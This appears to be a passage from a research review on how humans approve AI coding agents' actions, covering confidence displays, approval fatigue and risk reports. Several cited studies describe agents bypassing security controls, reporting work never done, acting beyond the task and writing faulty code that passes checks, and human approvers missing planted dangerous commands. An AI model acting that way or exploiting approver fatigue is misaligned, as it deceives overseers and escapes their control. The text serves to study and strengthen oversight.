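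Small samples often miss rare failures. A failure with a 2% chance of happening doesn't appear in 75% of samples of 14 draws, about the number people drew by hand in Kaufmann's experiments. It is absent from 36% of samples of 50 and 7% of samples of 130. Few overseers will click 130 times for one script, so a simulator could let them make a few draws by hand and then fill in the rest automatically, as Kaufmann's risk tool did, until the display matches the stated probability.

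No one has tested such a report on people who approve an agent's actions. The closest evidence, from Bradbury, is about a description that gave an average and several ranges but no probability for the rare loss. Stating a 2% probability might work better.

### Errors in the simulator's model

All these experiments graded people against the simulator's probabilities. Someone who learned them perfectly would still be wrong about the world if the simulator's model was wrong. The investment studies show how easily this can happen. Kaufmann's figures for American shares came from 1973 to 2008 and gave an average return of 8.95% a year. Bradbury's 2016 study used 49 years of data up to 2012 and gave 7.0% after a small fee. Over seven years, £100 would grow to an expected £182 under the first and £161 under the second. Users of each simulator would have recalled its results accurately and felt confident,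 but the two groups would have expected different returns.

People may not notice such choices. In the 2016 study, Bradbury and colleagues built seven-year returns by joining half-years at random, as if each were independent of the last. For another 174 people, they used real seven-year stretches of the market, which gave a distribution with the same yearly average and standard deviation but a different shape. The second group put 51.7% into shares at first, compared with 49.8% in the original group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

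An agent's simulator has the same weakness, and more draws can't correct it. If 4% of the actions the agent rated at 2% have gone wrong, the developers should set the simulator to 4% for such actions. They could also let the overseer change the rate, because a script with a stated risk of 0.5% reaches the approval threshold if its true risk is twice that.

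## Experiments with AI advice

Results from gambles and bus timetables may not carry over to an AI's reports, because the reader also has to decide how far to trust the AI. A smaller group of experiments tests this directly. In most of them, a person sees an AI's answer with some sign of how sure the AI is, then gives a final answer. Nobody in these experiments approves an agent's actions. Where the researchers set the AI's error rate, it was between 12% and 50%, so the results provide little evidence about failures as rare as 2%. Some of the AI systems are years out of date, but the experiments still help show how people read a confidence figure.

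### Percentages and counts in skin-cancer screening

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether each of 15 photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. Three showed cancer. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. They never learned whether they had been right. The AI, a small image classifier, got 12 of the 15 right.

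Each participant saw the AI's confidence in one of four forms:

- No confidence figure at all.
- The classifier's raw confidence, such as "AI Confidence: 82".
- A calibrated percentage, which the researchers had adjusted to match the classifier's accuracy more closely, such as "AI Confidence: 72".
- The calibrated figure as a frequency. For the same photograph, participants read that out of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

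Participants' first answers differed from the AI's half the time, and in 53% of these cases they switched to the AI's answer. People who use the confidence figure well should switch more often when it is higher, but only the frequency group did. The test statistic for the relationship between confidence and switching was 26.1 in that group and at most 0.3 in the other three, with values above 3.8 counting as significant. The people who saw percentages therefore adjusted their reliance on the AI no better than those who saw no figure.

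The frequency also made participants less sure of mistakes they shared with the AI. When both had given the same wrong answer and the participant kept it, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points out of 100 with no figure, rose by 10 with the raw percentage, and fell by 2.5 with the frequency.

No format protected people from wrong advice. When participants had initially been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated one and 57% with the frequency. Each rate is based on about 20 cases, so chance could easily explain the differences. But there was also little reason to expect protection, because the classifier's confidence was high for two of its three mistakes. It classified one cancer as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognized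 it as cancer. Someone who relied on the AI more when its confidence was higher would have accepted that mistake.

The frequency may have helped for reasons other than its use of a count. "AI Confidence: 72" does not explain what the 72 measures, while the frequency text states how often the AI would be right. That text also contains a second number that exaggerates differences. When confidence rises from 72% to 90%, the count of images that are really benign rises from 51 to 81, a change of 30 compared with 18 for the percentage. A fairer test would put the same explanation beside both forms. Participants did not feel that they understood the frequency better than the percentages.

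At first, participants answered "cancer" for 59% of the photographs, although the researchers had told them that cancer was the less likely answer. Cao and colleagues count the false alarms as errors. But missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary visit to a doctor, so by the cost-loss rule it can be right to answer "cancer" when the probability is well below one half. An experiment on overseers that scored only accuracy would have the same flaw, because a justified check would count as an error whenever the script turned out to be safe.

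### Single values, ranges and dotplots

A much larger study, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), found that the form of the report made no detectable difference. Participants read a description of a person and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. They made 40 such choices, using data from a census, a German credit file or school records, and learned after each one whether they were right.

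The first experiment, with 445 people, tested whether uncertainty information helps. People who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than those who had no AI, and those who also saw a picture of its uncertainty did slightly better still. The extra gain was about a quarter of the gain from the prediction, and was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). Participants' confidence in their own choices also matched their accuracy better when they saw the uncertainty.

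The second experiment showed all 600 participants a prediction with its uncertainty, but varied the picture. Half saw a single probability and half saw a distribution, and within each half the picture used either a needle or dots. The researchers had predicted that distributions would beat single values and that dotplots would show distributions better than needles. Neither prediction held for accuracy or confidence, and response times did not differ.

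The null result for distributions makes sense given what they showed. For each distribution, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of a person's record and calculated the AI's probability for each copy. The dots stood for these possible probabilities, not for possible outcomes like the minutes until a bus arrives. Such a spread adds little to a yes-or-no decision. If the clean-up script's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average loss from running it unchecked is 20 units, the same as at a known risk of 2%. An overseer who wants to keep average losses low therefore needs only the middle value.

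A spread of probabilities could still help an overseer decide whether to gather more evidence first, an option that participants in the experiment did not have. For example, if a trial run could show whether the risk was 0.1% or 3.9%, it might prevent many needless checks, whereas learning whether the risk was 1.9% or 2.1% would not change what the overseer does.

### Why wording mattered in one study and pictures did not in the other

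| | Cao and colleagues | Marusich and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50, in four groups | 600, in twelve groups |
| What varied | Percentages or a count, in words | Single value or distribution, shown with a needle or dots |
| Feedback | None | After every decision |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 76% to 88%, depending on the data |
| Main result | People followed the AI's confidence only with the count | No difference in accuracy |

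The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons and measured different things. Marusich and colleagues never compared a percentage with a count, and Cao and colleagues never tested a dotplot. A format can help people follow the AI's confidence without making them more accurate, and Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frequencies had this effect.

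The larger study had more statistical power. With 300 people on each side of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with about a dozen people in each group has the same chance only if the difference exceeds a whole standard deviation. The frequency effect in the smaller study was very strong, but each person contributed several decisions, so a few participants with unusual habits could have produced much of the effect.

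Feedback could matter even more, because people who learn after every decision whether the AI was right can work out what a display means by trial and error, which would erase any advantage of the clearer format. People without feedback must rely on the wording alone. An overseer who approves rare, risky actions seldom sees a failure and is in this respect closer to the participants who judged skin cancer. This is a reason to choose clear wording, even though the evidence for this particular wording is thin.

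The quality of the uncertainty estimates also differed. Marusich and colleagues knew the right answers and used them to choose and check their method, which they say would be "reckless and naive" without knowing them. Their first experiment therefore probably shows what people can do with unusually good estimates. Real agents will often supply worse ones.

Even with good estimates, few people improved on the AI. In the first experiment, 2 of 150 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of 148 who also saw uncertainty. Participants had the same information as the AI, so they had little to add. An overseer, however, may know something the agent doesn't, for example that the accounts department still needs the March invoices. No way of stating confidence can supply that knowledge, but a list of what the script might delete could prompt the overseer to use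 it.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied whether feedback can teach people to interpret a misleading confidence figure. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

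The AI was right half the time in every group. Its confidence was reasonable for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. In the fourth group it was reversed, so higher confidence meant a greater chance of error. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
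| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of that group never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that it is right:

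ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly a person responds to its confidence. This is the formula for decision weights in another form, with *b* in place of ln *δ* and *w* in place of *γ*. Participants started with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69, so they read 50% confidence as about 65% and 90% confidence as about 89%.

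After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

*b* ← *b* + *α*(*g* − *v*)

*w* ← *w* + *α*′(*g* − *v*) ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates *α* and *α*′ set the size of the shifts and can differ after right and wrong answers. At the average rates for the group with an overconfident AI, one mistake at 90% confidence lowers *b* from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59. The participant then reads the next 90% as 82%. People who failed to learn the reversed scale barely changed *w* after mistakes. Their learning rate was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for those who succeeded.

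Overseers would learn far more slowly than the participants, who saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. An overseer whose agent fails 2% of the time would need about 1,250 approvals to see as many. Participants also got feedback whatever they answered, whereas an overseer who blocks a script never finds out whether it would have failed. It would be safer for developers to correct the agent's stated probabilities using the pooled records of many overseers than to leave each overseer to learn the correction.

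Practice also can't help overseers if an AI's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In this experiment, the confidence figures distinguished them well enough that someone who used the figures perfectly could have judged 97% of trials correctly. The predictions of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, so no amount of practice with those predictions would teach an overseer which patches to reject.

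### What readers think the confidence refers to

People have to know what a confidence figure measures before they can correct it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and found that they interpreted confidence percentages in incompatible ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations within one interview.

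The last reading is the most dangerous for an overseer, because someone who sees "98% confident" and assumes that the agent has tested the script would have no reason to order a check. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the agent is confident that the script will run, remove the stale records or harm nothing else. "There is a 2% chance that this script deletes records the company needs" is longer, but it states which event the probability refers to.

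Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, icons for its sources, icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing. The researchers set any sign of confidence high or low regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised ratings of accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The effect did not differ significantly between versions, even though the percentage version used figures as far apart as 85% and 30%.

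Participants then learned whether the answer was right, and the type of indicator no longer made a difference. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.5 points after a right one. This fits the learning experiment, where known results quickly outweighed a misleading figure. But participants here judged a single screenshot with nothing at stake, and they rated the chatbot instead of deciding what to do, so the small effects don't show that an overseer would ignore the difference between a 2% and a 20% risk.

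### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

An agent's plan for the database may contain one doubtful step among many safe ones, and a single percentage doesn't show which step is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which answered four of them correctly. Participants could also follow links or search the web before answering.

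One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and a second saw one number for the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. A fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words gave the AI's answer 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no measure of uncertainty.

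By contrast, people who saw the diagram followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had already summarized the key information. People who saw the diagram or the single figure were also less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

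The groups differed in more than granularity. The shading used the probability of each word, while the other two figures came from asking the model for a percentage. A low word probability can mean that the fact is doubtful or that the model could have phrased the sentence another way. The diagram also added arguments that the other groups didn't see laid out, and these may have discouraged checking more than the figures did.

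The drop in checking is the more worrying result for an overseer. It did not measurably reduce accuracy here, perhaps because the questions were so hard that even participants who searched diligently often failed. One participant who reported verifying carefully was right only half the time. An engineer's check of a script should find errors much more reliably, so a diagram that made the check seem unnecessary could do more harm than it did in this experiment.

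The researchers deliberately left the model's estimates unadjusted, including cases where it was confident and wrong. This may explain why uncertainty information did not improve accuracy in their study, although it had improved it slightly in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues. The two studies suggest that developers should improve the estimates before they refine how they are displayed.

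### Predicted outcomes beside a recommendation

An AI can report what it expects each choice to lead to instead of its confidence. For example, an agent might recommend checking the script and add that running it unchecked costs 20 units on average and checking it costs 10. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of report in a pilot study on personal loans. In the study, 121 people decided on 12 applications with advice from an AI that was right on eight. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the predicted return from lending and from not lending, and a third saw which features of the application mattered most to the AI.

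People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong advice 71% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the recommendation and 63% for those who saw the important features. With so few participants, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). Most of the difference came from cases where the predicted return was negative. In these cases, people followed the AI's advice 81% of the time when they saw the predicted loss and 71% of the time when they saw only the recommendation (*p* = 0.08 for the difference across the groups). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

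People were right about 66% of the time, whether or not they saw predicted outcomes. Those who saw them were about 4 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 9 points more likely to follow wrong advice. Since two thirds of the advice was right, these effects cancelled out. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by about 3 points. Whether decisions would also have improved depends on how serious the remaining mistakes were, because losing one database can do more harm than many needless checks.

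The study tested a single expected figure for each choice, not a set of sampled outcomes. Stating a concrete loss seems to make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. A sample such as "March invoices deleted" is even more concrete, so it could well have a similar effect, but this has not been tested.

### Several answers instead of one

Research on AI advice has come closest to sampled outcomes by showing people several answers to the same question. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, gave each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions. Each person saw one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display, they rated their trust in the system, their workload and how human the system seemed.

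Showing ten answers had no significant effect on any of these ratings, but with 19 people, the study could have missed all but large effects. The interviews are more informative. People used the answers to check one another, and many treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. One person who kept getting the same main answer said "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

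The logic puzzle also shows how agreement among answers can mislead. It asks which of three girls has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family. Two of those eight later contradict themselves and settle on Clarissa. A reader who counted only the opening sentences would have been confident in the wrong answer, but could have noticed the problem by reading the reasoning.

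Conflicting answers seem to help people mainly by making them read more critically. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more AI-written answers to a question, some of them inconsistent with each other. Inconsistency lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their understanding of the information, and people who read two passages benefited more than those who read three. Contradictions within a single answer can also be a warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, so the answers with them may have been less convincing in other ways.

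Disagreement among sampled outcomes is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is poor evidence of safety. Twenty sampled outcomes of the clean-up script can all be harmless because the agent has misread the script or because twenty samples are too few to include a harmful one. An overseer who assumes that agreement means accuracy would miss both problems.

Variation also means something different in a set of answers than in a set of sampled outcomes. If ten answers name different inventors of the lightbulb, some may be wrong, but twenty sampled outcomes can all be right even if only one shows a deletion, because each describes something that could happen. An overseer used to comparing answers might dismiss the deletion as an outlier or decide that the agent is confused. A heading such as "Possible results of one run, from most to least likely" would make either mistake less likely.

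### Finding the rare line in a long list

Reading many outputs is tiring, so researchers have built tools to summarize them. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed GROVE, which merges the outputs into a single graph. Each output is a path through the graph, and paths overlap only where the wording matches. They had first interviewed 13 researchers, one of whom had enlisted her husband and a student to run the same prompts hundreds of times to find rare behaviour.

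Three experiments compared the graph with a plain list. In the first, 47 people judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied, and they were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph. In the second, 44 people answered questions about 20 outputs from one prompt, such as which name appeared most often or which output was implausible. They were about 6 points more accurate with the list, although only 26 people completed both versions. In the third, 40 people looked for specific differences between two prompts and were 10 points more accurate with the list. All participants saw many outputs, so the experiments didn't test whether seeing many is better than seeing one.

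Spotting a deletion among harmless results resembles the second task more than the first, which is a reason to use a list when reporting on the script. The graph's design also makes rare events harder to notice. It draws words larger and closer to the centre when more outputs contain them, and a slider fades the rarest words to make the graph easier to read. In a graph of possible script results, "expired sessions removed" would fill the middle of the screen, and "March invoices deleted" would be among the first words to fade. A display for overseers would need to merge the harmless results into one line with a count and show every harmful one in full.

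## Approving an agent's actions again and again

A coding agent can ask for approval dozens of times in a day, so its overseer learns about the risk from how earlier approvals turned out as well as from any risk description included with each request. When failures are rare, these two sources often give different impressions of the risk.

Suppose an overseer approves 50 scripts without checking them. Each has a 2% risk of a deletion, and no script's result affects another's. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one failure is 64%. More than a third of overseers in this position would see 50 clean runs, and they might decide that the warnings were exaggerated even though every report was right. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for other risks and numbers of approvals.

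| Risk per action | 10 approvals | 50 approvals | 200 approvals | 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

### Why a warning loses force

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) sorts people who face a risk by whether they have a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. A new overseer who reads that the risk of failure is 2% has only a description and, judging by the gamble experiments, will probably give a rare failure too much weight. Someone who has clicked through hundreds of prompts without reading them has only experience, and will probably give it too little. An overseer who reads the reports and remembers the results has both. With a new kind of agent that has no record and gives no estimate, the overseer has neither.

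People who have both a warning and their own experience often go by their experience. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of syphilis, which had 10.8 recorded cases per 100,000 people in the United States in 2018. At that rate, someone would need 6,418 partners to have an even chance of meeting an infected one, so a warning about unprotected sex contradicts most people's experience. Safety rules at work have the same problem, especially when ignoring them makes the job faster. Approving a script without reading the report also saves time on each approval.

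As with simulated runs, the order of warning and experience may matter. Drawing on experiments such as those in Barron, Leider and Stack's *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Hertwig and Wulff conclude that a warning has more influence at the start, when it can also make the safer choice a person's default. They add that its effect may fade as safe outcomes accumulate. But Harvey and colleagues at University College London found that warnings added to repeated choices could increase risk-taking, and that the amount of earlier experience made no difference. Stating the risk before the first approval is still sensible, but developers shouldn't expect one early warning to stay effective all day.

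A failure can also make people too cautious. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers took fewer risks for at least two months after a severe collision, then partly returned to their old habits in the third. People who oversee agents may react similarly. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), some users stopped an agent before it had made a mistake, particularly in tasks they had already repeated because of errors. An overseer who rejects every similar script after one deletion gets no further evidence that could correct the overreaction.

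### How much a clean record should count

An overseer is sometimes right to become more relaxed. If the agent's "2%" came from one failure in 50 similar scripts, 50 more clean runs lower the estimate to 1%, which meets the approval threshold. If it came from 20 failures in 1,000 scripts, 50 more clean runs lower it only to 1.9%, and the overseer should keep ordering checks. This is another reason for a report to give the counts behind its percentage.

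A clean record may also contain failures that nobody noticed. If the overseer notices only half of all deletions, the chance of noticing none in 50 approvals rises from 36% to 61%. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

Agents' errors may also cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of agents' errors with and without information about recent errors. That information improved the forecasts in logs of coding sessions and in a benchmark where agents failed at 270 of 9,017 steps. The analyses were exploratory, and the error labels in the coding logs were provisional.

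If failures clustered in certain sessions, experience would be even more misleading. Suppose one session in five is bad, with a 10% risk for each action, and the other four carry no risk. The average risk is still 2%, but 80% of 50-action sessions would pass without a failure, compared with 36% if failures were independent. After the first failure, the overseer would know that the session was bad and that the next action had a 10% risk. A report that still gave the average of 2% would understate that risk by a factor of five.

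### Users who have met the failures

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge agents' failures, both those they have encountered and those they haven't. The researchers used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as bypassing a security control, reporting work the agent never did, and continuing to run without making progress. In an experiment, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five of these kinds. For each one, they said whether they had encountered it and rated on five-point scales how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again.

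This produced 365 sets of ratings. In 187 the person had encountered the failure, in 114 they had not but thought it plausible, and in 64 they thought it implausible. People rated failures they had encountered as less severe than those they only thought plausible (by 0.60 points) or thought implausible (by 0.84). They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 and 0.98 points respectively. Mittal and colleagues link the pattern to the description–experience gap.

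That link is loose. In the gamble experiments, people who had seen the rare loss were more cautious than those who had missed it, but here people who had experienced the failure gave the lower ratings. The ratings also measured how bad a failure would be, while the gap is about how much weight people give its probability when they choose. Many of these failures were also common, since people had experienced the failure in about half of all cases.

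Other explanations fit the difference at least as well. Someone whose agent once edited an extra file may think of that mild case when rating "acts outside the task", while someone who has never experienced the failure may imagine a disaster. The study also recruited only frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a serious loss. And people who have experienced a failure may know how to repair it. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand, and still rated the failure as only slightly serious. Few participants had experienced the most serious kinds of failure, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for kind, which counts against the explanation that people had experienced only the less serious ones.

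The right response depends on which explanation is true. An overseer who can restore the invoices in ten minutes really faces a smaller loss, and should accept a higher probability of failure when approving actions. But if the overseer has seen only mild failures, they may be underestimating how bad the next one could be.

### How closely people look

Repetition also affects whether people read the requests at all. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive overseer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Whether people refuse the dangerous commands matters more than the overall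 approval rate.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the automated check as the default for new sessions on several plans. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a refusal rate of one in seven for commands that were meant to be obvious.

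At such rates, a prompt may not be worth the interruption. Suppose reading a prompt takes the overseer 1 unit of time, and the script has the usual 2% risk of a 1,000-unit loss. An overseer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous scripts saves an average of 2.7 units per prompt. One who catches 5% saves 1 unit, which only equals the time spent reading.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and those who reviewed less (67%). Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the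 code agents write.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make these developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This fits the idea that a warning does little to change people's behavior after a long run of safe approvals, although the survey can't establish causation.

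Rising approval can also reflect justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was justified to approve more but inspect just as closely. That expectation is doubtful, because better code needs fewer comments and, by the cost-loss rule, a reviewer should check less when the risk falls. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

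Even people who are paying attention may miss a fault with no obvious signs. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a hidden fault. People fixed 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

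Seeing the agent fail seemed to help people catch hidden faults, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If this result holds up, seeing a failure keeps an overseer alert for minutes, much less than the months seen in the young drivers.

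Many prompts also leave out what the overseer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command that runs a setup script without showing what the script will do. But better displays don't guarantee better judgement. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

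Users can't always review an agent's action in time to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 60 incidents in which users could step in only late or not at all, and 54 of them involved the more autonomous agents.

Asking more often is therefore a poor remedy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a system that sends a person 500 actions a day to approve can be less safe than one that sends five. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. Choosing the five is difficult, because reviewers who labelled 125 actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose adding deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and training people to recognize fatigue.

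### What to include in the reports

An overseer who approves many actions needs to know more than the risk of the next one. The table lists four things a report could include and how far researchers have tested each.

| Part of the report | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of this action | "There is a 2% chance that this script deletes records the company needs." | Many tests in gambles and some with AI advice, but not over a long run of approvals |
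| Cumulative risk | "If you approve 40 more scripts like this one, there is a 55% chance of at least one deletion." | Not tested with overseers |
| Recent failures and near misses | "Two of today's 30 scripts would have deleted invoices. A check stopped both." | Not tested with overseers |
| Replayed or simulated failures | A recording of an earlier deletion, or a harmless planted request | Used to measure attention, but not yet shown to improve it |

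The risk of the single action is still the figure to compare with the approval threshold. If the runs are independent, the fiftieth script has a 2% risk after 49 clean runs, not a 64% risk, and the report should make this clear. It should also state what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it, because the threshold depends on the loss. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt how recoverable an action is, and many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted to be able to reverse agents' actions before giving agents more freedom.

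Cumulative risk matters for decisions about the whole session. Suppose a backup costs 200 units and would make any deletion harmless for the next 50 scripts. If each script has a 0.5% risk, the average loss from running one unchecked is 5 units, which doesn't justify a 10-unit check or the backup. Over 50 scripts, the average loss is 250 units, so the backup is worthwhile. An overseer who considered each request separately would be correct to approve every one, but would never make the backup.

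When the risks differ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

again assuming independence. Small errors in the estimates add up. If the true risk is 4% instead of 2%, the chance of a failure in 50 approvals is 87% instead of 64%.

Reporting near misses tells the overseer about failures that they might not remember because no damage was done. Hertwig and Wulff describe a "curse of success" in public health, where vaccination makes measles so rare that people stop seeing the need for it. A check that stops every deletion could look unnecessary for the same reason. Memory is also a poor substitute for a log. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure before they read the scenarios. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. If failures cluster, a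 recent near miss is also a reason to raise the stated risk of the next action. Overseers may take "a check stopped both" as reassurance, so the report should also state how often the check misses.

Mittal and colleagues suggest letting users preview a task in a dry run and watch a replay afterwards. The best evidence that seeing failures helps comes from the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, including any faults they had missed. They caught 28% of the hidden faults before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the results, so there was no comparison group.

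Planted requests could give overseers the same kind of feedback, much as Anthropic's swapped commands did for its researchers. But they would also change what the overseer experiences. If one request in 20 were a plant that would delete records, and 2% of the real scripts would do so too, then 69 of every 1,000 requests would delete records, and 50 of those 69 would be plants. An overseer who worked this out might treat the next alarming request as another exercise. The agent could reduce this risk by revealing each plant as soon as the overseer decides and leaving plants out of the failure counts it reports.

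## Training a model to report risk well

A report cannot be better than the estimate behind it, and agents often misjudge their own work. Developers can try to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward can depend on the stated probability, the sampled outcomes, or what a reader believes or does after seeing the report.

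| What the reward depends on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The stated probability | Several training experiments, mostly with quiz questions |
| A set of samples | Training experiments with numerical predictions and diagnoses, but not with lists for overseers |
| The reader's belief | Training with a simulated reader, then a test with human readers |
| The overseer's decision | A proposal |

### Two scores for a stated probability

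A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. Let *q* be the agent's stated probability that the script will delete needed records, and let *a* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (*q* − *a*)². The logarithmic score is −ln *q* if *a* is 1 and −ln(1 − *q*) if *a* is 0. Both are penalties, so lower is better.

If the true chance of a deletion is *p*, the average Brier score is

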